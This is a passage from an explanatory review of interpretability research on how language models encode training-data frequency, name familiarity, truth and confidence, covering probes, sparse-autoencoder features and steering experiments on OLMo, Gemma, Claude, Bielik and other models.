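Merullo and colleagues counted names in OLMo's training batches, as described earlier, because they wanted to compare the counts with something inside the model. They used a linear relational embedding, a simple formula that imitates how a model gets from a subject to an object. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a hidden state s for the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. It ends with a hidden state o in the final layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". The formula replaces all the layers in between with

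o ≈ Ws + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a list of numbers. One W and one b serve every musician.

Researchers don't fit W and b to a list of correct answers. They take them from the model's own computation, much as a tangent approximates a curve. The curve y = x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the tangent there is 9 + 6(x − 3). At x = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. Because s and o each contain thousands of numbers, the slope becomes a matrix, called the Jacobian, which records how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. If F is the model's computation from s to o, and J₁ to J₈ are the Jacobians for eight example subjects, then

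W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

This slope usually turns out too shallow, so researchers multiply W by a constant.

Two scores measure how well the formula works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula predicts the same next token as the model, whether or not that token is right. Causality measures whether researchers can use the formula to control the model. They run the formula backwards to find the change in the hidden state for Miles Davis that should produce "guitar", make that change, and check whether the model now predicts "guitar". Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, because a model early in training may give one answer to nearly everything, which makes high faithfulness easy.

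### Thresholds for a good linear map

They applied the method to 25 relations, such as countries' capitals and famous people's mothers, in two OLMo models and the older GPT-J. A relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together on average. It correlated less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) and the objects (0.59) appeared separately.

Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs co-occurred, on average, at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations had high causality with fewer co-occurrences. Relations that had already passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of OLMo-7B's training total, usually had high causality by then, so the general improvement of models with training does not fully explain the result.

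A model can also recall facts that the formula handles badly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

These correlations compare whole relations, not single facts, so they don't show that a capital mentioned 5,000 times differs inside the model from one mentioned 50 times. Relations also differ in ways other than frequency, such as how many possible answers they have. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because that would have required pretraining models again with altered counts.

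### From the linear map back to the counts

They then tried to predict counts from the model. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on relations left out of its training data. One version used only the log-probability of the right answer and the model's accuracy over five trials. A fuller version added faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They considered a prediction correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

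When estimating how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared in OLMo-7B's corpus, the fuller version was correct about 70 per cent of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than the version without the linear-map scores. Its average error on a natural-log scale was 2.1 (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) without the scores. For subject-object pairs, the errors were 1.9 with the scores and 2.3 without them, and the fuller version was only marginally better than guessing the average count every time.

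The researchers also fitted the forest to one model and tested it on the other, without giving it any counts from the second model's corpus. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten.

| Count to predict | Model tested | With linear-map scores | Log-probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
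| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The standard deviations are around 0.1, so only the first row shows a clear advantage. The scores for pairs look high because most pairs have counts near the average, so the constant guess also scores well.

For objects, this comes close to the weakest of the four tests, since the linear-map scores carry information about frequency that the measured probability lacks. But an object's frequency is the wrong count for evidential weight. For the test item Menangle Park, a place in Australia, the forest predicted that "Australia" appears 2,986,989 times in GPT-J's corpus. The true figure is 3,582,602, but hardly any of those mentions concern Menangle Park.

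The forest predicted 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the question was about Prince William's mother, but 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The true number is 27,094. The prediction depends on how the model handles the particular subject, so the scores don't simply reflect a stored count for "Princess Diana".

The model doesn't need the scores either. Researchers obtain them by differentiating the model's computation at eight examples and running many edited versions of it, neither of which happens when the model answers a question. Being able to estimate the number of training mentions from the scores therefore doesn't show that the model uses such an estimate.

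### What makes a relation linear

A later paper, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), suggests what the linear-map scores may be measuring. In OLMo-3-7B, the formula matched the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. The researchers tested whether they could predict such differences without using the relation.

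Their method gives the model a neutral prompt, a name followed by "is known for", and uses averaged Jacobians to find which words the name's hidden state would tend to produce. They then checked how high the model's answer to the real question ranked among those words. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The formula therefore works best when the answer already ranks high among the words a name brings up. When the model wrote freely about cities, it named the right country 96 per cent of the time, but when it wrote about people, it named their mothers 10 per cent of the time.

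Frequent co-occurrence probably makes an answer more prominent, which would explain the earlier correlation. But prominence also depends on what else the model has learned about the subject. A fact mentioned 500 times in the training data could dominate what a model produces about an obscure village but rarely appear in what it produces about Paris.

The number of possible answers matters as well. When the task was to name the continent a landmark is on, the formula did better than Rohweder and colleagues' measure predicted. Each answer in that relation applied to 189 landmarks on average. When the task was to name the university a person attended, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could match it most of the time without distinguishing Oxford from Yale. Any of these properties could help a regression guess whether an answer is common, even if nothing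 in the model represents the amount of evidence for the fact.

### Asking models what is popular

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used a more direct method in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked two OLMo models how popular various people, places, organisations, works of art and products are. They also indexed the models' whole training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens and counted every occurrence of each name and its unambiguous aliases. From 5,000 randomly chosen entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000.

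The models rated each entity from 0 to 1,000, and separately judged which of two entities was more popular. Mozafari and colleagues turned the paired judgements into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each entity a strength and predicts that an entity of strength a will be judged more popular than one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). The table shows each ranking's rank correlation with the ranking by training mentions, averaged over the five types, with Wikipedia page views for comparison.

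| | All entities | 200 least mentioned of each type | 200 most mentioned of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, ratings | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, paired judgements | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, paired judgements | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's correlation of almost 0.80 mostly reflects an ability to tell very famous things from very obscure ones, because the sample contains only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned entities. A model that could separate these two groups but ordered the entities within each group at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75.

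The results within each group are better evidence of finer discrimination. Among the least mentioned entities, page views barely predicted training mentions, but the larger model's judgements still had a correlation of 0.31 with training mentions. With 200 entities of each of five types, a correlation that high is unlikely to be due to chance. It varied by type, though, from 0.48 for products to 0.14 for people.

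Part of the model's advantage over page views may come from the names themselves, because the strings being counted also appear in the model's prompt. A product named with ordinary words might turn up in the corpus more often by accident and also look more familiar to the model. Page views would not reflect that, because they concern the product, not its name.

### Inferred fame or sensed exposure

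The prompts were about popularity, not how often a name appeared in the training data. A model could infer that someone is famous from facts it has learned, such as that the person won an Oscar or played football for Brazil, just as a reader who had never heard the name could. Its judgement would then track training mentions only because well-known people appear in more text, and there would be no signal of exposure separate from those facts.

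*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* gives some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a model judges fame by checking what it remembers. When models were asked to report on their own knowledge, their reports tracked an entity's general prominence in text rather than what the particular model could recall. Checking memory should have produced the opposite pattern. But the result does not establish that models can detect how often an entity appeared in their training data. Most models train on similar text, so this ability would make their reports agree, but so would clues available to every model, such as a name or job title.

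A better test would use a model that has had much exposure but learned few facts. Chan, Huang and colleagues came close to this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) by following models from the start of training. They asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France was mentioned about three times as often in the training text. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to see which best predicted the model's choices: the number of mentions, the order of the names in the question or the true areas.

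Small models with 163 million parameters at first tended to choose the name mentioned more often in training. This tendency peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by 1,000. The models then tended to pick whichever name came first, or whichever came last, and began to answer correctly only if their training included enough worked comparisons. OLMo-2 32B, trained on ordinary text, went through these phases in much the same order. At its earliest public checkpoint, the number of mentions was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequently mentioned name is usually wrong. A model that inferred size from fame should have picked the less famous name in those versions.

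Frequency also appears to cause this behaviour. When Chan and colleagues chose training text that mentioned every country about equally often, the early phase was much weaker. This choice also changed what the text was about, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of frequency.

This is good evidence that exposure can affect an answer without any inference from facts, but a model does not need a sense of exposure to produce this effect. In its first few hundred training steps, a model gives common words a higher probability everywhere, and "France" is a more common word than "Brazil". That alone would make the model prefer "France" whatever the question was.

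Fully trained models still somewhat favour familiar names. Late in training, Chan and colleagues' small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that trained models often do not use figures they have learned when comparing two entities, and examines popularity as one of the cues they may use instead.

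Results from multiple-choice questions are mixed. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the question and the right answer the same but varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by page views. They report that wrong answers in their hardest condition were strongly associated with famous choices. However, every wrong option in that condition was more famous than the right one, so any mistake meant choosing a more famous name.

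Accuracy is more informative, and it hardly changed for several of the models tested. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9 per cent with randomly chosen wrong options, 45.5 per cent when they were all more famous than the right answer, and 44.9 per cent when they were all less famous. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores varied more, at 65.1, 58.7 and 67.3 per cent in the same three conditions. The drop when the wrong options were more famous suggests that fame can lead a capable model to choose a wrong answer, although the experiment used page views and cannot separate fame from training frequency.

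### Where models store the frequency of words

Researchers have found a more direct record of frequency for words. To turn its last hidden state h into probabilities, a model uses an output embedding, which contains a vector eᵥ for each token v in its vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of h and eᵥ, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found that a linear regression on tokens' output embeddings explains 86 to 89 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of a token's average output probability in GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-J. A regression on random numbers explained almost none of it. In Pythia's saved checkpoints, the same kind of regression recovered each token's frequency in the training corpus. This worked from very early in training, before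 most parameters had moved far towards their final values.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found the corresponding direction d in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of up to 405 billion parameters. The score that d gives to each token is close to the logarithm of the token's frequency, f(v), plus a constant. Any last hidden state can be split into a multiple of d and a remainder, h = λd + c, so the probability of a token is

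p(v) ∝ f(v)^λ × L(v),

where L(v) depends only on the remainder c. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, λ = 1 favours it by a factor of 10,000, λ = 0.5 by a factor of 100, and λ = 0 not at all.

The value of λ is high at the start of a passage, when the model has little context, and falls as the text gets longer. When the researchers spliced two unrelated articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. When they shuffled the words, it stayed high. This resembles the beta model of a coin, in which the prior counts for less as tosses accumulate. But λ concerns how informative the current text is about the next word, not how many training documents support a fact.

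Unlike the linear-map scores, this quantity directly affects the model's output. Reducing λ to 65 per cent of its usual value eliminated 14 per cent of the errors that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made on a set of school mathematics problems, apparently because common words no longer displaced more relevant ones. Changes of the same size in a random direction only made the model worse. The best setting helped all nine models tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

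Some individual neurons also adjust how much word frequency influences a model's predictions. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes on the way to its output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, fixed neurons in the final layer of a small Pythia model at their average values, one at a time, and measured how the predictions changed. They then repeated the calculation while holding the word-frequency part of the output constant. For a few neurons, this removed much of the effect, so those neurons must act mainly by changing that part.

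One of these neurons makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to plain word frequencies. It does this by suppressing common words, because the model was on average predicting them even more often than their frequency warranted. Liu, Arora and colleagues argue that such neurons affect the model's use of word frequency only to the extent that they change λ. According to a review of earlier work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the neurons involved in processing rare tokens are coordinated but scattered through the network, and do not form a separate module.

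None of this gives a model the number of times a fact appeared in its training data. Alan Turing was born in London, and so were many people whom almost nobody has written about. The direction d gives "London" the same score for all of them, because the score depends on the word rather than the person.

### Signals for entities and facts

Frequency might also affect hidden states in the middle of the network, where a model could use that information before choosing an answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that entities seen more often in pretraining tend to produce hidden states with larger norms, meaning greater length as vectors. Known-entity features, which respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names, may be a related signal. Both signals concern the entity as a whole, so they would not distinguish Dante's birthplace from a detail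 of his life that only two documents mention.

Frequency can also affect hidden states without leaving a count in them. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine models trained on four corpora. Models tended to represent large numbers as closer together when those numbers were rarer in the corpus. A researcher could use that spacing to estimate how steeply frequency falls as numbers get larger, but in the model the closer spacing makes large numbers harder to compare.

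The missing experiment would train a probe to predict the co-occurrence count of a single fact from hidden states, among facts to which the model gives the same probability. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge from training text to model internals, now provides suitable data. Its corpus of 3.6 billion tokens marks about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities. Nearly a million entities have exactly one hyperlinked mention, and about 13,000 have more than 1,000. But in November 2026, Chan and colleagues still listed the question of whether models have an internal representation that tracks even the frequency of entities as future work.

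## Does a model's sense of familiarity differ from its estimate of truth?

Language models have familiarity signals, internal patterns that separate well-known names from obscure or invented ones, but nobody has yet found an internal count of how often a single fact was mentioned. A familiarity signal might be a first step towards representing evidential weight, because a model has little evidence about anything that rarely appears in its training data. To count as weight, the signal would have to be separate from the model's estimate of what is true and do more than distinguish well-known names from unknown ones.

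### Features for known and unknown names

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks hidden states into parts without using any labels. It is a small separate network that turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed vector of the same length as x, each a is the amount of that vector present in x, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in rebuilding x and every a that is not zero. The network therefore describes each hidden state with a few vectors, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic. Researchers call each vector a feature and infer its meaning from the passages that activate it.

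Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

They then scored each feature by the share of known names that switched it on minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 10 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find features that work for every kind of entity, they ranked the features by their worst score across the four types. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

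Next they changed the features in the chat version of the model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Adding the vector for unknown names to the hidden states made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the direction for unknown names from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the vector for known names reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the hidden states.

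This partly satisfies the third of the four tests, in which changing a signal should change behaviour. But a change in weight should not affect the probability of the first answer, and this intervention probably does. Attention heads are parts of the model that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown vector made these heads attend less to the name. The intervention therefore seems to interfere with both recall and the decision to answer.

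The definition of "known" also limits what we can learn about training frequency from these features. A name that appears thousands of times in the training data counts as unknown if the model misses every fact in the test, and an obscure song counts as known if the model guesses its genre and year. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. Their features track whether a model can recall facts about a name, which usually, but not always, means the name was mentioned often.

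### A default refusal and a familiar name

In 2025, researchers found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features switch one another on and off. In a chat, features linked to being unable to answer are active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "unable to answer" features. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it cannot find a record of him, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

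The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave a vague reply such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but for Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal, which suggests that recognising the name had been enough for the model to answer.

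These are case studies of a few prompts, and the traced features are only part of the mechanism. Switching on the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. He tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he listed 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The famous names included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented ones were in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". He asked the models to say in one sentence who or what each name referred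 to.

Brzezinka read the signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. His two main measures need no training labels and describe how concentrated a layer's activity is across its neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ². The first measure is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.001 if a thousand neurons share it equally. The second is the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the activity is more spread out.

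The better of these two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and at every model size. A trained linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates such figures, but when Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the AUROC rarely exceeded about 0.70 for the untrained measures or 0.74 for the probe. Probes trained on one group of names averaged an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the others, so the signal is not specific to athletes or cities.

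Accuracy changed far more with model size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had another language model grade the ones about famous athletes. The strict count in the table requires all five answers to pass a bare check for correctness. The lenient count does too, but allows harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

| Athletes | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
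| AUROC, famous against invented | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| AUROC, famous against obscure | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| AUROC, obscure against invented | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| Famous athletes fully correct, strict (of 42) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Famous athletes fully correct, lenient (of 42) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

The smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but under the strict standard it did not describe any famous athlete correctly in all five answers. The small models mostly identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. A model's familiarity with a name is therefore weak evidence that the details it gives are correct.

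Brzezinka also tried to separate the famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong, with inconsistent results. A probe on the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.93, but only nine athletes were in the wrong group. On the smallest model, the most evenly divided comparison gave 0.58. Disagreement among the five sampled answers seemed to do better, predicting correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, for whom every description was wrong, so some of the success must come from familiarity, which separates famous names from the rest.

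The models almost never acted on the signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. The prompts asked for a single sentence, which may have discouraged refusals but didn't rule them out. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and only 7 of the famous ones. Whether familiarity affects refusal probably depends on post-training, which would fit the wide variation in how often leading models abstain.

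Refusals can also have little to do with familiarity. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training cutoff. The model refused none of these 153, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Pushing the model's hidden states in one direction made almost any wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third of those openings became actual refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden states worked equally well. Pushing in the other direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Unlike the Gemma experiments, this one changed whether the model declined without damaging its knowledge.

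The Bielik study is good evidence that familiarity and accuracy do not always match, but weak evidence about training frequency. Each group has only 42 names, the three categories are very broad, and Brzezinka assumed rather than measured how often each name appeared in training. Only the answers about athletes were graded. Some of the signal comes from the spelling of invented names, since the models also separated obscure names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, but spelling cannot explain the near-perfect separation of famous names from real but obscure ones.

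### Do truth probes partly read familiarity?

Researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. If most of the right answers in a probe's training set concern well-known subjects and most of the wrong ones concern obscure subjects, the probe can score well by detecting whether the subject is familiar to the model rather than whether the answer is right.

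*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests this by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. If a model has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, its answer is a guess with little connection to her name. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association between him and the city, though he wasn't born there. The researchers distinguished the two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

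In LLaMA-3-8B, 94 per cent of the answers about the least popular subjects were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, these figures were 34 and 14 per cent. The table shows how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers. The first three rows show probes, and the last two show methods that use a single number.

| AUROC | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
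|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method detected guesses about unfamiliar subjects (unassociated errors) well but did much worse on false answers built from familiar associations. A single overall score would hide this difference because unassociated errors made up 84 per cent of LLaMA's mistakes. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on them and 0.69 on the others would score about 0.89 overall.

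The researchers then trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it would otherwise make an unassociated error. It refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but also 28 per cent of those that would have led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly. So when its answer would have drawn on what it had learned about the subject, it refused at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions that would have led to them.

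Part of this contrast arises because the researchers defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject's name at least as much as a typical right answer does, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers in some respects. The probes could still have detected another sign of error, but they detected only a weak one.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), however, provides the best evidence that truth probes measure more than the familiarity of names. Wu and Wei built pairs of statements that share a subject and differ only in the answer, for example that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or in the United States Marine Corps. A score based only on the subject's familiarity would be the same for both statements, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. With up to a million labelled examples, their truth probe reached 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model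 (half a billion parameters) and 0.944 on the largest (72 billion).

The probes could still be measuring how strongly the name and the answer are associated. Darnell and the Army presumably appear together in more documents than Darnell and the Marine Corps do, so a probe for association would also pass this test. The substitute answers were true of somebody else, whereas the associated errors were answers that the model had rated most plausible. A stricter test would use false answers that appear with the subject more often than the true answer does, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the probe then ranked Canberra higher, it would be measuring more than co-occurrence.

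Fiction offers another way to separate familiarity from truth, because fictional statements can be familiar without being true of the real world. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 21 models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of the other statements as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many real truths were no longer classed as true. This number was generally higher when the relabelled statements were about made-up names, such as "Norminsk", than when they came from well-known fiction, such as a statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific.

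This would be expected if familiar fiction lies closer to true statements than unfamiliar nonsense does in a model's hidden states. But the groups differed in size. The geography set had 700 fictional statements and up to 1,752 with made-up names, so relabelling the statements with made-up names changed more of the probe's training data.

A correctness probe can also pick up clues in the question itself. Kazei compared probes with classifiers given only each question's wording, subject area and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. But on Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on balanced sets of quiz questions, and it kept most of that advantage when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions. One possible reason is that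 Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, a step that the published accounts of the other models don't describe. Errors may therefore be much easier to detect with a probe in some models than in others.

Another probe seemed to track whether a model kept its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to quiz questions, then left it unchanged while a user asked again. The model repeated 81 wrong answers on 80 different questions, and the probe's score rose for 79 of those questions, which should not happen if it measures truth. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. The result held for new questions on Qwen2.5-7B but not on four of the other models, so it is more a warning about one probe than a general finding.

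### Accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence seems to rely on different information from a probe that predicts accuracy from the model's hidden states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had three families of models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when they asked only how likely it was to answer correctly.

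They compared the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random vectors with 3,584 numbers, the length of this model's hidden states, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions were almost unrelated.

Accuracy and stated confidence may still vary together when their probes are at right angles, because hidden states are not spread evenly in all directions. Miao and Ungar also calculated each direction by subtracting the average hidden state when accuracy or confidence was low from the average when it was high. With this method, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it answered and rated itself in one reply. The relation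 between the directions depends on the prompt and on how researchers measure it.

The confidence direction controls the confidence that models report. Adding or subtracting it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48 per cent to as high as 88 per cent or as low as 18 per cent. A model's report of 90 per cent confidence may therefore have little to do with the internal information that best predicts whether its answer is right.

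Two other studies found that stated confidence leaves information out, but their results differ on how much hidden states reveal about accuracy. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, raising AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logical reasoning. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), hidden states predicted both stated confidence and a calibrated measure of confidence, largely independently of each other. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

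An accuracy probe estimates how likely an answer is to be right, which is closer to a credence than to evidential weight. Its output might also partly reflect familiarity, since models answer more accurately about common subjects. None of these directions measures evidential weight, and none of these studies tested for it by comparing facts that models recall equally accurately but that are mentioned different numbers of times in the training data.

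### A count or a gate?

A pseudo-count keeps rising as evidence accumulates, but a familiarity signal could switch on once a model has learned enough about a name and change little afterwards.

The Bielik results fit a gate slightly better than a steady rise in familiarity with mentions. If familiarity rose steadily, obscure real names would fall between invented names and famous ones, so famous names should be easier to separate from invented names than from obscure ones. For athletes, famous names were easier to separate from obscure ones in three models, and the fourth showed no difference. The gaps were all below 0.05, which Brzezinka considers too small to interpret.

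Karpathy's name activated the known-answer features less strongly than Michael Jordan's did, which suggests that the signal comes in degrees, even if the model uses it to make a yes-or-no choice between answering and refusing. It is unknown whether the signal's strength varies with the number of mentions, the number of facts learned or something else.

An average can't show whether a model's familiarity signal is graded or all-or-nothing. Brzezinka found a weaker signal in Gemma-4 for Polish athletes and musicians, many of whom it apparently knew little about. Each name might have produced a weaker signal, or fewer names might have triggered the signal at all. Ferrando and colleagues left out the entities about which a model got exactly one fact right, which would have been the most useful for distinguishing these possibilities. The models' own popularity judgements correlated weakly with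 training mentions even among rare names, which suggests that some finer information exists. At most, these results support a coarse signal with a few levels, and none of them shows it still rising between a hundred mentions and a thousand.

### Entities or single facts?

Most of the familiarity signal comes from the entity named in the prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so in a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the hidden states at the name cannot depend on which fact comes next. A probe on those hidden states separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.91, and a probe at the end of the prompt reached only 0.93. A signal fixed at the name fails the second of the four tests, which requires the signal to respond to the particular fact.

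Some evidence suggests a more specific signal. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in chat models that activate differently before right and wrong answers, measured just before the answer begins. The best one in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it activated on passages about unknown or undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire. But the questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar entities, so some of this feature's success may also come from how familiar the names were.

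In Mistral, the AUROC for unassociated errors rose from 0.81 at the name to 0.92 at the end of the prompt, a much larger gain than in LLaMA. The later hidden state may contain information about the particular fact, or it may only reflect that some kinds of question are harder. A study could distinguish these explanations by comparing facts about the same person while holding the kind of question constant and measuring the number of mentions.

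## Are frequently seen facts harder to overturn?

Evidential weight might show up in how a model responds to contrary evidence, as well as in familiarity signals. If each mention of a fact in training counts like a coin toss, a contradicting sentence should change a model's answer about an obscure fact more than its answer about a common one. Researchers have mostly tested this by putting false sentences in the prompt. Models do tend to keep their answers about common facts more often, but the effect is often weak and depends heavily on how the researchers pose the question. An answer that starts with a high probability should also be harder to overturn than one that starts with a low probability, even if it has no extra evidential weight.

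### A score for susceptibility

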